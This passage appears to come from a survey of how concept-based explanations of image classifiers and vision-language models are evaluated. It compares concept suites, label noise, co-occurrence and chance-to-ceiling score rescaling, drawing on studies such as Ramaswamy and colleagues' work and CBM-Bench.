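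The ranking suggested that ink affected answers about darker skin with or without example cases in the prompt, but answers about lighter skin only without them. To test this, the researchers painted four purple dots on generated pictures of skin, and the model's output changed as predicted. Adding dots leaves no hole to fill, but the pictures contained no lesions, so the test does not show how often ink would change a diagnosis on real photographs.

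In OpenFlamingo-4B, the words "neck" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant", and the top images showed faces and scalps. The model also gave "malignant" a lower probability for generated images with faces or scalps than for images of plain skin. This is weaker evidence than the result for ink, because the two sets of images could differ in other ways. On chest x-rays, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, both signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

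## How results change from one concept suite to another

Most of the results so far come from one suite at a time, so it is unclear how much they depend on the choice of suite. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by explaining one model twice, using the same methods but different labelled photographs.

### One model, two sets of photographs

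The model was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two sets of photographs, 19,733 images from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal, were subsets of Broden with labels for objects and their parts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues began with a simple regression that predicts the model's output for a scene from the true concept labels, with a penalty that removes most concepts. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights for three scenes.

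| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The link between corn fields and dogs in the Pascal column may be due more to Pascal's images than to the model, since dogs appear in 12.0% of them and only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The two datasets also show the same type of scene differently. Pascal's bedroom images mostly show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room.

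Network Dissection, which names units by their overlap with labelled regions, was also sensitive to the change. Of 123 units that passed its threshold on both datasets, 60 got very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Some units might respond to both concepts, so the researchers checked each unit's overlap with both. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, which counts 69 renamed units instead of 60, reports that only seven passed the threshold for both concepts.

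That check probably misses some units, because the two datasets use different words. ADE20k has the label "autobus" where Pascal has "bus". Nine of the renamed units were labelled "bus" with Pascal, and all nine had an overlap of zero with "bus" on ADE20k. Two of them were labelled "car" with ADE20k, so they may respond to vehicles in general.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Two random directions in this layer's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the two vectors were only slightly more alike than random directions.

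Differences in which objects appear together can't easily explain such a low cosine. In the earlier example of cars and roads, even a very strong association left a cosine of 0.78. Much of the difference may come from the fitting, since many weight vectors can separate the same photographs almost equally well. Training two vectors on separate halves of ADE20k would show how much they differ when the dataset stays the same. Testing the ADE20k vectors on Pascal would show whether the difference affects detection.

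Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's training data. Their supplement offers a way to measure this resemblance without concept labels. They reset the model's last layer and retrained it on the labelled images to reproduce the model's own predictions. The retrained layer reproduced 63.7% of them on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. For a bottleneck model trained and tested on CUB, the figure was 89.3%. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the model an explanation from each dataset could capture. Pascal's figure may be lower partly because it has only half as many images from which to learn 365 scenes.

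These experiments used image classifiers, not VLMs, but related evidence exists for CLIP. *Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used CLIP to score 13,933 concepts on eight datasets and measured how much each concept's score varied from image to image. These variances had a correlation of only 0.3 between a dataset of animals and one of electronics. An explanation built from the most variable concepts would therefore use a different set of concepts for each dataset.

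### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

If a model recognises bathrooms by first detecting showers, showers should be easier to learn than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear probes for Broden's concepts on embeddings from a ResNet-18. They scored concepts and scenes by average precision, adjusted as if each appeared in one of every 365 images. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. With a similar adjustment, the median on CUB was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

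They then examined explanations from IBD, a method that splits the model's output for a class into contributions from concept vectors. For ten randomly chosen scenes, they compared each scene with its five most important concepts. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they explained, including all five for "bathroom" and all five for "kitchen". For example, "bathroom" scored 43.3% and "shower" 18.8%.

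However, the comparison favours the scenes, because their scores come from a network whose layers were all trained to recognise scenes, while the probes used fixed embeddings. Some concepts also had little more than ten positive examples. The result is therefore stronger evidence that there are too few labels to learn the concepts well than that the network does not use showers. Either way, an explanation that cites "shower" relies on a vector that detects showers poorly.

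### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 people to use the explanations. Participants marked which of the listed concepts were in a picture. The program added up the weights of the marked concepts for each of four scenes and took the scene with the highest total as the participant's prediction of the model's output. A participant who marked every concept correctly would always have predicted the output correctly. A comparison group saw ten example images per scene instead of concepts.

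| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts that people found | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People took more time with longer lists and missed more of the concepts, but their predictions hardly changed. The advantage over example images is too small to rely on, because individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 22 to 30 points and each group had only 25 or 50 people.

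Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and told them how many of the model's predictions each one got right. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32, though they note that developers might accept more complexity than these participants, who had little experience of machine learning. The limit applies to each explanation, so a suite can have a thousand concepts as long as each explanation uses only a few.

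### Five kinds of suite side by side

| Suite | Unit labelled | Who labelled it | Concepts | Location | Co-occurrence | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | Pixel; whole image for scenes and textures | People; a program for colours | 1,197 | Masks | Moderate | Decodability, localization; alignment and reliance if one edits the images |
| CUB | Whole image | One crowd worker per image, usually followed by a vote per species | 312, usually cut to 112 | Points for 15 body parts | Very strong after the vote | Decodability; localization roughly |
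| VAW | Object | People, for 0.6% of possible labels | 620 | Box around the object | Moderate | Decodability; alignment in part |
| CLEVR-type scenes | Object | The rendering program | 15 in CLEVR | Exact, if the program saves it | None, if properties are independent | Decodability, alignment, localization; reliance if one re-renders the scene |
| Matched pairs | Difference between two images | The simulator or the editing instruction, often with a human check | 1 to 79 in the sets described here | The edited area | None within a pair, apart from side effects | Decodability, alignment; reliance if one compares the model's outputs |

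The co-occurrence entries are rough because co-occurrence varies from concept to concept. VAW can be used to answer part of the alignment question because many of its negative labels concern objects of the same type, such as a car that is not red.

Suites with more control over which concepts occur together have fewer concepts. Broden has over a thousand, while the largest set of matched pairs has 79. Research on bottleneck models has mostly used CUB, the suite with the least control. *Measuring What Matters* found that 72 of 123 papers on these models since 2020 used it.

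### When the ranking of methods holds

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tests the same six bottleneck models, all using a ResNet-50, on three suites: CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. The last two include outlines of object parts. "Hard" models pass only yes-or-no concept values to the final layer, while "soft" models also pass graded scores or vectors. The table shows localization, the share of a concept's Grad-CAM heat map that falls inside the labelled region.

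| Model | Type | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM | Hard | 0.376 | 0.164 | 0.074 |
| SCBM-A | Hard | 0.371 | 0.135 | 0.067 |
| SCBM-G | Hard | 0.344 | 0.141 | 0.062 |
| Standard bottleneck | Soft | 0.280 | 0.112 | 0.064 |
| CEM | Soft | 0.403 | 0.145 | 0.066 |
| MCBM | Soft | 0.260 | 0.174 | 0.056 |

All the scores fall from CUB to PartImageNet and again to Pascal-Part. Smaller parts lower the score expected by chance, so they would cause such a fall even if the models were equally good on all three suites.

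The ranking changes too, mainly because of MCBM, which comes last on CUB, first on PartImageNet and last on Pascal-Part. The rank correlation between CUB and PartImageNet is 0.03 for all six models but 0.8 without MCBM. This is probably because MCBM learned the concepts well only on PartImageNet, where its concept accuracy was 98%, compared with 72% on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part. The other models reached at least 95% on every suite. The ranking also depends on the heat map method. With Input×Gradient instead, MCBM ties for first place on CUB and leads on Pascal-Part.

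Other rankings were stable. On all three suites, hard models leaked less class information than soft ones, and their predictions matched individual concepts more exclusively. Among models that discover concepts without labels, the two based on Matryoshka SAEs were the least likely to combine visually distinct things in one concept.

Earlier comparisons were similarly mixed. Hide and Seek, the groups of latents that Klotz and colleagues formed, and the highest patch score each beat their alternatives on every dataset, but TCAV's rank and the best dictionary size changed between datasets. Large differences between methods seem to carry over to other datasets more often than small ones.

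### Three causes of a different score

A method may score lower on a new suite because the concepts are harder, because more labels are wrong, or because fewer concepts occur together, so the method can no longer predict one from another.

The program that generates CLEVR scenes supplies correct labels and can balance the properties, which makes it possible to see the effect of the concepts themselves. Stein and colleagues compared methods that find concepts in a vision transformer without using labels. For "red", ACE had an AUROC of 0.735 and dictionary learning 0.710. For "sphere", ACE had 0.610 and dictionary learning 1.000. A suite made up mostly of colours could therefore rank these methods differently from one made up mostly of shapes.

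*Measuring What Matters* isolates the effect of labels by training bottlenecks to classify the same robot pictures using the same concepts, once with true concept labels and once with labels from CLIP. With true labels, the ECBM had the lowest class accuracy of the three models, at 74.0% against 85.8% for the CEM and 86.1% for the ProbCBM. With CLIP's labels, its accuracy rose to 83.8%, above the ProbCBM's. Its concepts had not improved, though. Correcting all of them raised accuracy to 84.3% in the ECBM trained on true labels but lowered it to 72.9% in the one trained on CLIP's.

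For random label errors, one can estimate the damage to concept accuracy. If a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of the method's own mistakes, a method with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, which gives a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e).

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 78% corresponds to a true accuracy of 85%. Carefully relabelling a sample of test images gives the share of wrong labels needed for this correction. The correction fails for systematic errors, which can even raise scores. For example, a model can match CUB's voted labels by recognising the species.

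Co-occurrence also tends to raise scores, so researchers have to look for it within the test set. In the photographs that Nicolson and colleagues used for "hedge", many hedges stood beside a path or road. A researcher could score a "hedge" detector separately on images of hedges without paths and paths without hedges. If it does much worse on these than on images with both or neither, it probably relies on paths. If the concept is merely hard to see, scores should be lower on both groups of images. Random label errors should also lower both scores, but those scores recover after relabelling.

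### Why a score needs a baseline and a ceiling

Even if a method works equally well on two suites, its scores can differ because random guessing scores higher on one of them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scores SAE latents on six datasets by the area under the precision-recall curve. On this metric, a random ranking scores about the fraction of examples that have the concept, which is 0.14 on average for the seven emotions in one dataset and 0.001 for the thousand object classes in another.

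The highest achievable score differs as well. If the embeddings contain little information about a concept, or the labels are poor, no method that reads them can do well. A linear probe trained on many labelled examples gives an estimate of this ceiling. One can then express a score as the share of the distance from chance to the ceiling:

(score − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

The following numbers are invented. A method for finding concepts without labels has an F1 of 0.65 on suite A and 0.45 on suite B. Concepts are present in 40% of the images in A and 10% of those in B. Marking every image as positive gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of images with the concept.

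| Invented example | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Method's F1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Chance (mark every image) | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Ceiling (supervised probe) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Share of the distance covered | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The method scores higher on suite A but barely beats marking every image there, while on suite B it recovers most of what the probe can find. Rescaling scores between the chance level and the ceiling can't change the ranking of methods within a suite, because both values are the same for every method.

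The choice of baseline depends on the method. For concept scores from a VLM's text encoder, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* uses random strings such as "ehxrpq" as control concepts. The range of scores differed greatly across four VLMs, and one, SAIL, gave high scores even to random strings, so a threshold that works for one model may be meaningless for another.

A supervised probe trained on too few examples can also set the ceiling too low. On VAW's colours, the probe that de Senneville and colleagues trained on 16 images per colour scored 55.0%, while their own method scored 72.5%. With four possible colours, chance is 25%, so their method would cover 158% of the distance from chance to the probe's score. A probe can also set the ceiling too high if it relies on other concepts that occur with the intended one. A method that detects only the intended concept would then look worse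 than it is.

The natural ceiling for a bottleneck model's class accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that receives the true concept labels. Alshami and colleagues' AR-CBM classified 72% of images correctly on CUB but only 9% on PartImageNet. PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concept labels reached only about 12%, so the AR-CBM achieved about three quarters of the ceiling. The soft models reached 71% to 75% on PartImageNet, far above it, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the yes-or-no concepts do not contain.
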